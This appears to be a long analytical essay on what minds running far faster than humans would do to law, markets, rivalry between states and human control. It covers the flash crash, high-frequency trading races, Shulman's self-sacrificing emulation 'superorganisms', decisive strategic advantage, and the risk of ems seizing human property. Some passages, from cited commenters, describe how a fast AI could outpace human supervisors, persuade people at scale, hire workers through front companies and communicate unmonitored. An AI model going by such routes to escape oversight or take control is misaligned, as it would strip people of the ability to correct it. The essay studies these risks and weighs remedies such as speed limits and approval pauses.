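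Disputes between minds running at different speeds are harder to settle. A trial that lasts a subjective month for a party at 1,000× lasts more than five subjective years for a party at 64,000×. If the court runs at 64,000×, the slower party has to speed up and have its mind run within about 230 metres of the courtroom to take part naturally. Distance would matter less if the arguments were written. At 1,000×, an appeal court on another continent could answer within subjective minutes, so light delay wouldn't prevent a single legal system from covering the Earth.

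Such institutions might not appear in time. Hanson expects competition to select for better laws, better-run firms and new ways of making decisions. Alexander calls this a dangerous way to forecast, and compares it with John Watkins's prediction in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Courts with fast staff could keep pace with fast litigants, but nobody might agree to set them up, and the rules might be unfair to slower minds.

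Ems who can no longer compete at work can retire by running more slowly, which costs less. In Alexander's example, an em costs $100 a year to run at human speed and has saved $10. At a thousandth of that speed, it costs ten cents a year, which a 1% return on its savings would cover forever. It would experience about a week every 20 years. The example leaves out the cost of storing the mind. If the ratio of storage to computing prices were the same as in the earlier estimate for today's hardware, the yearly bill would be about 66 cents, and the em would need $66 in savings.

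Such a retiree could chat naturally with someone 15 million kilometres away, about 40 times as far as the Moon. But the rest of the world could change or collapse within what feels to the retiree like a short time. If civilisation had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would last a century on average, or about 36 subjective days at a thousandth of human speed. Hanson accepts this risk and notes that an em running at a millionth of human speed would experience about one minute of a two-year em era.

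### How far can social science see?

In his longer review on Econlib, Caplan accepts Hanson's technological premise but complains that "the reasoning simply isn't very rigorous." One of his ten objections is that a bottleneck as simple as zoning could stop the building boom Hanson describes, since even the most welcoming places on Earth have plenty of rules. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that people could have made the same argument before farming or industry, and that the book is mainly about what happens once someone overcomes the obstacles. He also expects the incentive to overcome them to be strong, since the first city to do so might quickly dominate the rest.

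That reply defends the forecast by making it more conditional. Hanson usually assumes competitive markets and little regulation, and his forecast about cities depends on both. If a government capped the height of data centres or limited copying, the city would be different, although conversation at 1,000× would still be limited to 15 kilometres.

Caplan also thinks that employers would copy only the most docile, "robot-like" people and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90% of the book's details wrong. Hanson challenged him to test this on five random pages, and Caplan then put the figure at 80%. By Hanson's count, Caplan disagreed with 12 of the 19 claims on which he had given a usable verdict, or 63%, and half of those disagreements came from the assumption that ems would be robot-like. Hanson objects that the most productive people alive today are nothing like robots.

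Neither score measures accuracy, because there is no em society to check the claims against. According to *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson wants readers to judge the book by how well it applies mainstream academic findings to its starting assumptions. By that standard, the arguments about delay do fairly well, and most of them don't depend on ems' personalities, since docile and rebellious workers wait equally long for a reply.

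Alexander likes the book but finds its level of detail hard to believe, including two pages on what ems might say when they swear. Hanson cites Watkins's predictions of 1900 as an example of successful long-range forecasting, but Alexander counts only eight of the 28 as even somewhat correct. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson says that Alexander accepts nearly all the claims within the book's main focus and disputes only how likely the scenario is and how good it would be. That reading is generous, because Alexander's doubts about detailed forecasts apply to the main focus too. Each extra step, from signal delay to city size to social class, adds another chance to be wrong. Hanson states only modest confidence in the analysis, expecting it to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations if the key assumptions hold.

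## What would speed differences do to rivalry between firms and states?

Fast minds would have their largest advantage in contests where the first to finish takes most of the reward. Most countries grant a patent to whoever files first, so a rival who files the same invention a day later gets nothing. The first trader to spot an underpriced share profits by buying it, and the purchase itself corrects the price. A company that repairs a software flaw before attackers find it loses nothing, but even a better repair may be useless a day later. The first state to develop a reliable missile shield could threaten its rivals until they caught up. In many other contests, finishing first brings little reward. For example, a restaurant that opens a month after its neighbour can still win customers by cooking better food.

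### What is a month's lead worth?

A mind at 1,000× that starts a month before its rival gets about 83 subjective years to itself. It can put all 83 years into the project only if the project is pure thought, because waiting limits the gain, as Amdahl's law describes. The table shows how long a rival at human speed would need to match what the fast mind achieves in its month:

| Share of the project spent thinking, at human speed | Time the rival needs to match the month |
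|---|---|
| 100% | 83 years |
| 99.9% | 42 years |
| 99% | 7.6 years |
| 90% | 10 months |
| 50% | 2 months |

Code-breaking might be near the top of the table, while a new fighter aircraft would be near the bottom because somebody has to build and fly it.

If a rival reaches 1,000× a month after the leader, it can then do the same work in the same time. The leader stays one calendar month ahead, however many subjective years that month contains. A head start therefore matters most if the leader can use it to do something the rival can't undo later, such as filing a patent or breaking into the rival's computers.

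A lasting difference in speed puts the slower side further behind with every project. If a design needs 100 subjective years of thought and 30 days of testing in real time, a mind running at 1,000× finishes it in about 67 days and a mind at 500× in about 103. After five such designs in a row, the slower mind is about six months behind.

### When the slowest part is a person

Suppose a program takes an hour to analyse a cyberattack, and an officer then takes five minutes to approve a response. The officer accounts for 8% of the delay. If the program becomes 1,000 times faster, it needs only 3.6 seconds, and the officer accounts for 99% of the delay. Speeding up the program further would hardly help, but replacing the officer with an AI that decides in three seconds would cut the response time from about five minutes to less than seven seconds.

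In a footnote to *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern argues that competition will eventually favour replacing the people who direct specialised programs with AI. He is answering people such as Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who thinks general AI will never be profitable because specialised programs will always beat it at any particular task. Gwern replies that somebody still has to choose and direct those programs. As the programs get faster, the total time for a task approaches the time the person takes to do their part. People don't get faster, but AI can keep improving, so at some point an AI will be slightly better than a person at using the programs. The same competition that favoured specialised programs will then favour removing the person. Gwern quotes a passage on the "time-domain operational advantages" of autonomous systems over adversaries limited to human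 planning speeds.

The argument is strong for decisions that rivals make often and under time pressure. It is much weaker for a navy choosing a submarine design that it will use for 40 years, because deciding in three seconds brings no advantage. People can also make some decisions in advance. The officer could spend a week writing rules for which responses the program may use, then let it apply them without further approval. This keeps a person's judgement in the process, but the officer loses the chance to notice that an attack is unlike any the rules cover.

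Rivals could agree to keep the slow human step, but each would be tempted to cheat, and the advantage of cheating is greatest when everyone else complies.

### Races that last microseconds

Financial markets are a good test of Gwern's argument because traders there already profit from being faster than their rivals. High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade.

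Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied how high-frequency traders profit from small delays between markets. One of their examples is a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded around New York, both of which follow the same index of large American companies. Their prices are almost perfectly correlated over a minute, but the correlation disappears over a thousandth of a second. When the futures price jumps, somebody is briefly still offering the fund at the old price, and the fastest trader buys it and profits almost without risk.

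Competition did not remove these trading opportunities. Between 2005 and 2011, the time a typical one lasted fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each stayed about the same, so traders had to be faster to get it. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area, which saved three milliseconds on a round trip.

Budish and colleagues blame the race for speed on exchanges processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose ten firms are equally fast, and one has offered shares at a price that news has just made too low. It tries to withdraw the offer while the other nine try to accept it. If the order of arrival is random, it succeeds only one time in ten, even though it saw the news as soon as the others did. To protect itself, it charges a little more on every trade, and ordinary investors bear that cost.

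Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, later measured these races directly. They obtained 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including the failed orders that usual market data leave out. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), gives the main results:

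- There were about 71,000 races a day, which made up roughly a fifth of trading volume.
- The average gap between the winner and the first loser was 79 microseconds, and the most common gap was 5 to 10 microseconds.
- A race was worth only about £2 on average. Worldwide, the researchers estimate, such races are worth about $5 billion a year.

Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both the wins and the losses, so being among the fastest did not guarantee a win. They had to keep spending to remain competitive.

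Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A trader who is 5 microseconds faster than a rival would benefit only if news arrived in the last 5 microseconds of the interval, a 1 in 20,000 chance. Otherwise, both traders' orders would go into the same auction, and the better price would win. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut what investors lose to spreads and price movements by 17%.

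Such auctions would do much less to help people competing with fast minds. At 1,000×, a tenth of a second is 100 subjective seconds, long enough to consider an offer, while a person would hardly have time to see it. An exchange could give people ten minutes between auctions, but the fast minds would then have about a subjective week. The rule works well between rivals of nearly equal speed, and it shows that an institution can make a small speed advantage almost worthless without banning anything.

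Trading supports Gwern's argument where decisions are small, frequent and easy to score. Firms that insisted on human approval for every order would lose these races. Competition has moved people away from individual trading decisions, but they still write the programs, set limits on losses and decide which markets to enter.

### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

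At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the same share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly that volume came. High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first. By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000, and the remaining buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the futures price steadied and began to rise.

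Many individual shares and funds kept falling, partly because small investors had left standing orders to sell if prices dropped. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

The evidence that high-frequency traders caused the crash is weak. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account trading the futures contract that day and on the three days before, and found that the high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed prices in the same way during the crash as before it. These traders didn't cause the collapse by suddenly changing their behaviour, but they couldn't stop it either. Together with slower market makers, they never held a net total of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the investor was trying to sell.

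Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, also contributed to the crash by deceiving the market. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted using a program to place huge sell orders that he meant to cancel. On the day of the crash, these made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the futures market, and the program changed them more than 81,000 times. Sarao cancelled them about five minutes before the trading halt, so they helped create the imbalance but cannot fully explain the crash.

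The flash crash shows how quickly automated decisions can go wrong when no person has time to intervene. But the selling program followed a simple rule and, unlike a fast mind, could not analyze why prices were collapsing. A mind running at 1,000× would have had nine subjective days to think between 2:32 and 2:45, and more than an hour during the five-second halt. Fast minds might therefore avoid this failure, but they could still cause others, for example if thousands of copies of one trader made the same mistake at once.

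Fixed pauses seem to be a useful safeguard. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batch auctions would also make small flash crashes less likely, because more buyers and sellers would be available at each price. Both measures require everyone in the market to follow the same clock, and no exchange can impose one on rival states.

### Copies that would die for one another

Speed would matter more if the group that had it could also act as one. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members were willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims.

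A superorganism's first advantage is economic. The owner could save an emulation when it is most rested and alert, then start short-lived copies from that saved state, like Hanson's spurs. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity several-fold. A superorganism could also try a new teaching method on thousands of copies, keep the best pupil and delete the others. Its members would agree to take part, though most people would refuse.

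The second advantage is trust. Before copying an emulation, its government could test its loyalty in staged situations and inspect its software. It could then fill an army or a police force with copies and replace each one with a fresh copy before its views had time to change. Replacement matters more for fast minds, because an officer running at 1,000× experiences nearly three years in a day and could change sides in that time.

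Shulman expects the competition to spread from firms to countries. A country that banned self-sacrificing copies would grow more slowly than one that allowed them, and if economies doubled every few weeks, a small difference in growth rates would soon produce a large gap. If two economies started out equal, and one doubled every four weeks and the other every five, the first would be six times as large as the second after a year. If their doubling times were instead 15 years and 18.75 years, which is the same ratio, the gap after a year would be less than 1%.

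A superorganism might also weigh the losses of war differently. In Shulman's example, a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could regard the same losses as a temporary loss of hardware, since it could run the lost members again on computers built with what it captured.

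The example depends on the attacker keeping enough computers, power stations and factories to rebuild. This might be hard if most emulations lived in a few dense cities. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a few large bombs could then destroy the whole population. Hanson expects emulations to fear the destruction of war even if they don't fear death, and thinks big cities would mean fewer small wars but more big ones.

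Shulman also describes how copies could help keep the peace. Two countries that distrusted each other could put copies of officials from both sides into joint inspection teams. The teams would run inside tamper-resistant software that both countries could examine, and could send only short, public messages. After each inspection, the software would return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they could not take military secrets home. The inspectors could also run as fast as the projects they inspected. A human inspector who visited a weapons laboratory running at 1,000× speed once a month would miss 83 subjective years of work between visits.

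In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that shared values would hold such large groups together. Evolution and human history have produced much stronger loyalty within a single body or a small team than within a species or a nation. Copies doing different jobs would learn different things, which might be hard to merge. If their owner kept resetting them to one original, they would stop adapting, and a rival with more varied workers might innovate faster. Hanson also thinks that contracts and property rights would provide most of the same benefits. For example, an em could agree, before a copy was made, to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

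Hanson's reply is persuasive about business, where it implies somewhat larger groups of like-minded workers but nothing close to a single group running the world. It is less persuasive about war, because contracts work when a court can enforce them, and no court can force a powerful state to keep a promise. Shulman's inspection teams would be most useful in that situation, if anyone could show that the software around them was secure.

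### Would attackers or defenders gain more?

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also connect the risk of conflict to computer security. They conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can reliably protect their processors, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal. A group that stole processors could use them to run more minds, or faster ones, and those minds could help steal more. Each side would then have a reason to attack before the other did.

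The effect of speed on cyberattacks is hard to predict because it depends partly on whether the defenders speed up too. Suppose an attacker has to get through five defences, each of which takes ten hours of thought, and the defenders need 30 hours to notice and block the attack. At human speed, the attack needs 50 hours and fails. If the attacker runs at 10× while the defenders remain at human speed, the attack needs only five hours and succeeds. If the defenders also run at 10×, they block the attack after three hours.

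The outcome depends on which side has to wait for the outside world. A login system that accepts one password guess a minute limits an attacker to 1,440 a day, however fast the attacker thinks. A defender may find a flaw in a second but need weeks to repair it in a hospital that can't switch off its machines. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI could affect such contests and finds no single answer to whether it will help attackers or defenders overall.

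Fears of attack can be dangerous even if exaggerated. A LessWrong essay on multipolar civilisation, meaning a world with several rival powers, describes a common argument in security circles that if attackers usually win, each state should strike its rivals first. A fast rival makes waiting seem riskier because it could prepare an attack between one cabinet meeting and the next.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend developing emulation sooner and in the open. On slower computers, the first emulations would be slow and few, so societies would have more time to adjust. If fast computers came first and only a brain scan was missing, the first successful project could immediately run many fast copies. They also think, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before scientists fully understand them. Openness helps only if computers are secure, because otherwise publishing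 the software would also help thieves.

Computing power has grown so much since 2014 that much of the time for an early, gradual start to emulation has passed. Other kinds of powerful AI will also probably exist before emulation arrives, and they could help both attackers and defenders.

### Could one actor pull decisively ahead?

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one firm or state overcome all the others, whether or not it chooses to do so. Speed could create such a lead by giving one side more time to prepare. If a government needs a week to notice a threat and agree on a response, a rival running at 1,000× has 19 subjective years to prepare for that response. The leader could use part of its lead to improve its own software, which would increase its speed and lengthen the lead. The leader might also be easier to govern. Hanson expects strong central rulers to be more feasible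 among ems, because rulers could run faster than their subjects and give sensitive jobs to their own copies. Shulman argues that a large enough economic or technological lead could let one power disarm the rest.

But a leader would have trouble keeping others from catching up. Rivals can buy similar chips, or take over data centres in their own territory. Once they know that something works, they can stop spending money on alternatives. They can also steal the leader's work. Shulman expects unprecedented incentives for piracy, because emulations would make up a larger share of business costs than any software does now. A thief who copied a mind after it had run for a month at 1,000× would get everything it had learned in 83 subjective years. Copying a human emulation over a very fast connection would take about half an hour, by the earlier estimate.

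Factories and energy are the other obstacle. A new chip plant or large power station takes years to build, so a leader with one month has to rely on existing machines. It could design a better missile in an afternoon but could not build a thousand of them by the end of the month.

The United States had a longer lead with nuclear weapons. It tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. In those four years, the United States never disarmed its rival. It had few bombs at first, and using them would have meant a terrible war. A fast state could face similar difficulties today, because it could not find an enemy's missile submarines by planning alone.

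Whether a leader could win quickly and decisively therefore depends mostly on what it could do with existing machines, and so more on its rivals' computer security than on the exact speedup. If a fast mind could take control of rivals' computers, it would gain hardware, block their research and perhaps disable their weapons within a month. If those computers were well defended, the leader would have to build what it needed, which would give rivals time to copy it or form an alliance against it.

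Emulations are unlikely to provide the first such lead. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that human emulation will arrive several years after AI reaches human-level general ability, if that AI helps to develop it. At the earlier limit of about 5×, a month's lead would allow five months of thinking, and rivals would already have cheaper AI. Other kinds of AI could provide a larger lead, particularly in software, where computers can test most results.

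A balance between several fast powers would not necessarily be safer either. *The Polarity Problem*, an essay on whether one advanced AI or several will dominate, argues that people could keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small countries do now. But it warns that people could become "civilian casualties" of long and pointless wars between AIs, even if many of those AIs were on their side.

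### Would faster minds make the economy grow faster?

The size of a lead also depends on how fast economies grow. Hanson calls it a myth that the speed of ems would raise economic growth very much. In his model, a faster mind needs proportionally more hardware, so a given stock of computers supplies the same number of hours of labour at any speed.

The strongest objection is that some of the most valuable work cannot be spread across more minds, because each discovery in a field may depend on the last. Under the pessimistic rule of thumb from the debate about slow corporations, 1,000 times as many researchers produce only about 16 times as much. Researchers who think 1,000 times faster could produce up to 1,000 times as much on the same hardware, though only where they don't have to wait for experiments. Hanson argues that innovation would matter less to an em economy because more of its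 growth would come from adding hardware and workers. That is plausible for the first few doublings, but less so once the economy has used up the best sites and the cheapest energy and needs new ideas to keep growing.

Hanson nevertheless expects the em economy to double every few weeks. He cites stronger competition and the greater importance of computers, but his main reason is that factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. A common textbook formula shows why this matters:

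output ∝ capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

Today, a country can double its machines much faster than its workforce. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only 26%, because there aren't enough people to use them. If factories can also double the number of workers, output doubles, and the larger economy can then double both again.

Hanson bases the figure of a few weeks on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and on the history of growth. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years since industry began. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 67 times faster again with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 3 and 12 weeks.

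Two jumps are very little evidence for a third. The factory estimate has a more serious weakness, because a factory that produces its own weight in machine tools still needs steel, chips and electricity from elsewhere. If most equipment could double in a month but power stations took three years, the economy would soon have more machines than it could power. It could then grow faster than its power supply only by using energy more efficiently or finding a quicker way to generate it. Caplan rules out even a doubling in one year. That seems too confident, since no past economy could manufacture its own skilled workers, but Hanson's forecast requires every essential input to speed up.

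The disagreement matters greatly for rivalry. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path a month apart. If their economies double every month, the leader's is always twice as large as the other's. If they double every three years, the leader's is only 2% larger, and at today's growth rate it is 0.4% larger.

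## What would become of people who live at ordinary speed?

People who live at ordinary speed could lose control of events even if nobody attacked them, because too much might happen before they could decide how to respond. Hanson expects them to live well anyway, as retired owners of part of the fast economy. That depends on fast minds respecting human property for what would seem to them a very long time. Fast minds might also have moral claims that people could find difficult to honour.

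### Too fast to steer

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* sets out the worry in four steps. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.)

1. Advanced AI may cause very rapid changes in technology and society.
2. People need time to make considered choices. They have to notice a problem, understand it and respond before it grows, and faster change leaves less time for this.
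3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. A future that people don't help to choose will probably be bad by their standards.

The comparison is with a car's stopping distance. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 72 kilometres an hour travels 30 metres before braking, and better brakes don't shorten that distance.

People at ordinary speed would have difficulty supervising even one fast mind. Suppose a mind running at 1,000× makes one important decision per subjective day, or one every 86 seconds of real time. A supervisor who spends ten minutes on each decision and works eight hours a day can check 48 of the 1,000 decisions it makes each day. Checking them all would take 21 supervisors, and a million such minds would need 21 million. The mind would also make about seven more decisions while someone checked the first, and if the first contained a mistake,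 it might base all seven on it.

Speed alone does not support the fourth step. A patient under anaesthetic makes no decisions for hours and usually benefits from the surgery. Losing control to fast minds is dangerous if they want the wrong things or make serious mistakes, because people would have no chance to correct them.

Critch illustrates the ten-million-fold speed difference in his essay with a slow-motion film of a train pulling into a station, in which the people on the platform hardly move. He asks viewers to picture a year in which AI acts at high speed all over the world, among people who are as still as plants and could be taken apart for fuel. One reader calculated from the camera's frame rate that the film slows the scene by a factor of only about 26, so its two minutes cover 4.6 seconds. Those seconds would last 77 minutes for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, and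 almost a year and a half at Critch's ten million.

Critch has tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of whom saw the film, and says that it made all of them more thoughtful. That is some evidence that the comparison is persuasive, but not that people would end up like plants. Unlike plants, people can design the faster minds, own property and write laws before those minds arrive, though they may not do these things well.

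### What would hold a fast mind back?

Critch's readers objected that machines and materials wouldn't speed up along with the mind. Making a drone fly 100 times faster takes at least 10,000 times the energy, because energy of motion grows with the square of speed, and no existing drone could withstand flying that fast. An AI that thought 100 times faster than a human pilot might choose its targets better, but the drone would take just as long to reach them.

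An AI that needed people's help would also have to persuade them at their own pace. A commenter replied that it could talk to thousands of people at once and give each its full attention. A mind running at 1,000× has 17 subjective minutes during a one-second pause, so it could look up facts and consider several wordings before the other person noticed any delay. It could give up on anyone it couldn't convince and call someone else. Another commenter suggested that it could set up companies and pay employees to do whatever required a body.

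This would make the AI less dependent on people, but it would still need them to repair power lines and run chip factories. Those workers could refuse or report what they saw, though such refusals would matter less as robots improved. The plan would also be hard to keep secret unless the AI could communicate unmonitored. One commenter asks sceptics to imagine a conflict in which one side can act on only four days a year. That side would be at a serious disadvantage even if its tanks were as fast as the enemy's.

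AI Impacts lists several other objections. AI may not accelerate change much more than earlier technologies did, and it isn't clear that deliberate steering has played a large part in humanity's survival. AI could also help people detect and respond to dangers more quickly. This last objection is a good reason to expect fewer disasters, but a weaker one to expect people to stay in control. A defence that has to work within seconds can't wait for human approval, so it might protect people while leaving the decisions to machines.

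### Speed limits, pauses and fast agents

The simplest remedy would be to limit how fast a mind may run. An inspector could check an emulation's speed by comparing simulated time with wall-clock time. Other kinds of AI have no such measure, so a law would have to limit something cruder, such as computational steps per second. Under a limit of 10×, owners could also replace one mind running at 1,000× with 100 copies running at 10×. The copies would be slower at serial work, and people could follow any one of them more easily, but the total activity would be the same.

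Firms would have a constant incentive to break a speed limit, because one that secretly ran its designers at 20× could finish serial work in half the time its rivals needed. Hanson lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures of his scenario, cases where competition produces a worse result than people could reach by agreement. A worldwide speed limit would need strong surveillance, as Hanson warns a worldwide limit on copying would. Enforcement would be easiest while running a fast mind still required a large, visible data centre.

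A second possibility is to let minds run fast but make them pause for human approval before important decisions. The cost depends on how often they pause and for how long. For the mind that makes a decision every 86 seconds:

| Decisions that need approval | Length of each pause | Effective speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 minutes | 126× |
| One in 100 | 10 minutes | 935× |
| One in 100 | 1 week | 14× |

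Brief pauses for rare decisions would therefore slow a mind so little that many owners might accept them. Week-long pauses, which a parliament or a court might need, would take away almost all the mind's speed. Either rule needs a definition of an important decision that a clever mind can't evade by splitting one large step into many small ones. Rivals would also have to pause for the same reasons. Otherwise, each side would face pressure here too to remove people from decisions, and would be tempted to call fewer of its decisions important.

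People could also hire fast agents. A person at ordinary speed can't negotiate with a company run at 1,000×, but a lawyer run at that speed could do so on the person's behalf. The client would have to trust the lawyer a great deal, because even with daily check-ins, the lawyer would work alone for 2.7 subjective years at a time. To keep the lawyer's loyalties from shifting, the client could use Shulman's method and start a fresh copy each morning, but each copy would know about earlier negotiations only from notes.

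Competition favours hiring agents, so this remedy is more likely to last than a speed limit. But it will probably weaken over time, because clients who interfere less will often get better deals. After a few years, a client might own the results of decisions they neither made nor understood.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, propose something similar for a whole society. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the rules protecting humans, including when they design the next generation of minds. These minds could work as fast as anyone who wanted to break the rules. But their makers would have to give them the right values, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is acceptable to design a mind to consent to its role. Many people would object if parents used genetic engineering to make their children obedient.

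### Retired owners

Hanson expects people's fortunes to depend on what they own when the em era begins. They couldn't compete with ems for wages, but they would own the land, shares, bonds and patents from which the em economy grew. Their share of the world's wealth would fall as ems built up their own, but the value of that share would rise quickly. If investments doubled every month along with the economy, $10,000 would become $41 million in a year. Alexander imagines the owners as a "doddering Neanderthal aristocracy" who spend enough on a cheeseburger to keep thousands of ems in luxury for life. A person with no savings would have no income from work or investments, and Hanson advises people to move into assets that don't depend on wages.

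Hanson hopes that ems would treat humans as people now treat the retired. Workers don't kill pensioners for their savings, partly because they know and love some of them, and partly because doing so would threaten the laws and markets that everybody relies on. Ems might hold back for the same reasons if they used the same courts and banks as humans and had many human friends, so Hanson recommends mixing em and human institutions. Ems would also expect to retire themselves. Alexander adds that slow em retirees, living on their savings like humans, might become a powerful political lobby for slow, rich people.

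In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so the locals' respect for property matters more than whether they share the retiree's values. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related argument for giving AIs legal rights. They use game theory to argue that under current law, humans and AIs would each do best to permanently disable the other, whatever the other side did, even though the conflict would harm both. They think letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for harm would reduce this danger. Such rights would give AIs a reason to maintain the legal system, but human owners who no longer produced anything would still depend on that system more than the AIs did.

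Caplan thinks Hanson's forecast for humans is better than its wording suggests. In a review for Econlib (2016), he says that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers "marginalized" if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. But he doubts that human-like ems would let humans keep such wealth. He calculates that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would be about 40% per human year.

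That figure follows from a simple formula, if the risk is the same in every generation:

chance of seizure = 1 − (1 − risk per generation)^(number of generations)

Caplan's 40% implies about 100 generations a year. At 1,000×, with a new generation every 25 subjective years, there would be 40 a year, which gives these results:

| Human years | Em generations | Chance of seizure at 0.5% per generation |
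|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 18% |
| 2 | 80 | 33% |
| 10 | 400 | 87% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 99.8% |

For a person to have a 95% chance of keeping their property through a 30-year retirement, the risk of losing it would have to be below about 1 in 23,000 per generation. No human government has protected property for anything close to 30,000 years.

The risk might change over time. If ems had respected human property for 500 subjective years, the custom might be very strong. Humans would also own a shrinking share of the world's wealth, so ems would have less to gain by taking it. But in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), Caplan expects the danger to grow as ems develop their own identity and lose their social ties to humans. Hanson's em era lasts only a year or two in human time, which limits the danger from ems but leaves open what would happen to human owners afterwards.

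Caplan doesn't fear this outcome, because he expects ems to be too docile to rebel. He and Hanson also disagree about how bad it would be. In another Econlib (2016) post, Hanson scores possible futures from 0 to 10. He gives 2 to a future in which humans continue without AI until they naturally die out, 5 to one that reaches the em era, and 4.9 to one in which biological humans die out a year after the em era begins. Caplan is appalled that human extinction lowers the score by only a tenth of a point. Hanson replies that a tenth of a point is an enormous harm if the whole future is enormously valuable. His scores make sense only if the lives of ems matter about as much as human lives.

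### Does a fast mind's pain count for more?

Suppose a person and a conscious mind running at 1,000× are in equally intense pain, and a technician needs ten minutes to treat each of them. Whichever one waits suffers for an extra ten minutes, which the fast mind would experience as almost a week.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, propose that when the length of an experience matters morally in itself, we should measure it in subjective time. This principle would give fast minds priority over people who live at ordinary speed. They don't argue for it, and they distinguish subjective time from a person's impression of time. For example, someone on a stimulant may feel that an hour has been very long, but their brain is probably running at close to its usual speed. Bostrom (2006), in *Desire, time and ethical weight*, applies the same measure to desires,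 so a desire counts for more if it lasts longer in subjective time.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2023) doubts that how long an experience feels makes it better or worse. One theory is that time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to external events. A driver whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour recalled that the few seconds before the car stopped had seemed like five minutes. Mogensen sees no reason for a pain to be worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts go by faster.

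Another theory is that experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and that a faster mind has more of them per second. If a person were briefly unconscious between frames, extra frames could make a pain worse by filling the gaps. But this effect has a limit:

greatest increase in badness = 1 + (length of gap ÷ length of frame)

If frames last 10 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 40, a pain could become at most five times worse, even for a mind running at 1,000,000× speed. This assumes that frames stay the same length as they become more frequent. It also assumes that pain should be measured in clock time, since the pain is worse only because it fills more of each second.

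Many people reject clock time because of a thought experiment that Mogensen describes. Scientists record all the activity in a woman's nervous system throughout her life, then replay it on computers. One replay takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but both contain the same thoughts and feelings in the same order. It seems obvious that neither life is better. Mogensen answers that the two lives match only if we pair their moments by subjective time, which assumes the conclusion. To show that such a match isn't enough, Mogensen imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for either one second or two. We can pair every moment of the shorter pain with an identical moment of the longer one, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

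This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that experiences must be equally bad if their moments match. It is less effective against the view that the amount of mental activity matters, because a mind in pain for twice as long at the same speed goes through twice as much activity, while the two replays go through the same amount. A reader's reply to Mogensen makes a similar point with two identical brains that undergo the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other.

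Measuring by clock time also has strange consequences. A happy 80-year life run at 1,000× would contain only 29 days of happiness, and the computer's owner could increase that total by slowing the machine down, even though the mind would have no extra thoughts. Mogensen doesn't fully endorse clock time, allows that neither measure may be fundamental, and admits that the intuition for subjective time is hard to give up. Subjective time seems the better measure for copies of the same mind at different speeds. It is harder to apply to minds of different kinds, which may have no common unit of experience. But even someone who gave subjective time only a one-in-ten chance of being the right measure, and averaged the two measures by their probability, would count a minute of the fast mind's pain about 100 times as heavily as a minute of a person's.

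### How much should people keep?

If welfare counts in subjective time, fast minds could have a strong claim to resources. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human can from the same resources. They list speed as one of nine ways a digital mind could become one. A digital mind that could pay for the hardware could live through a thousand extra subjective years before next December, which even a rich person can't buy.

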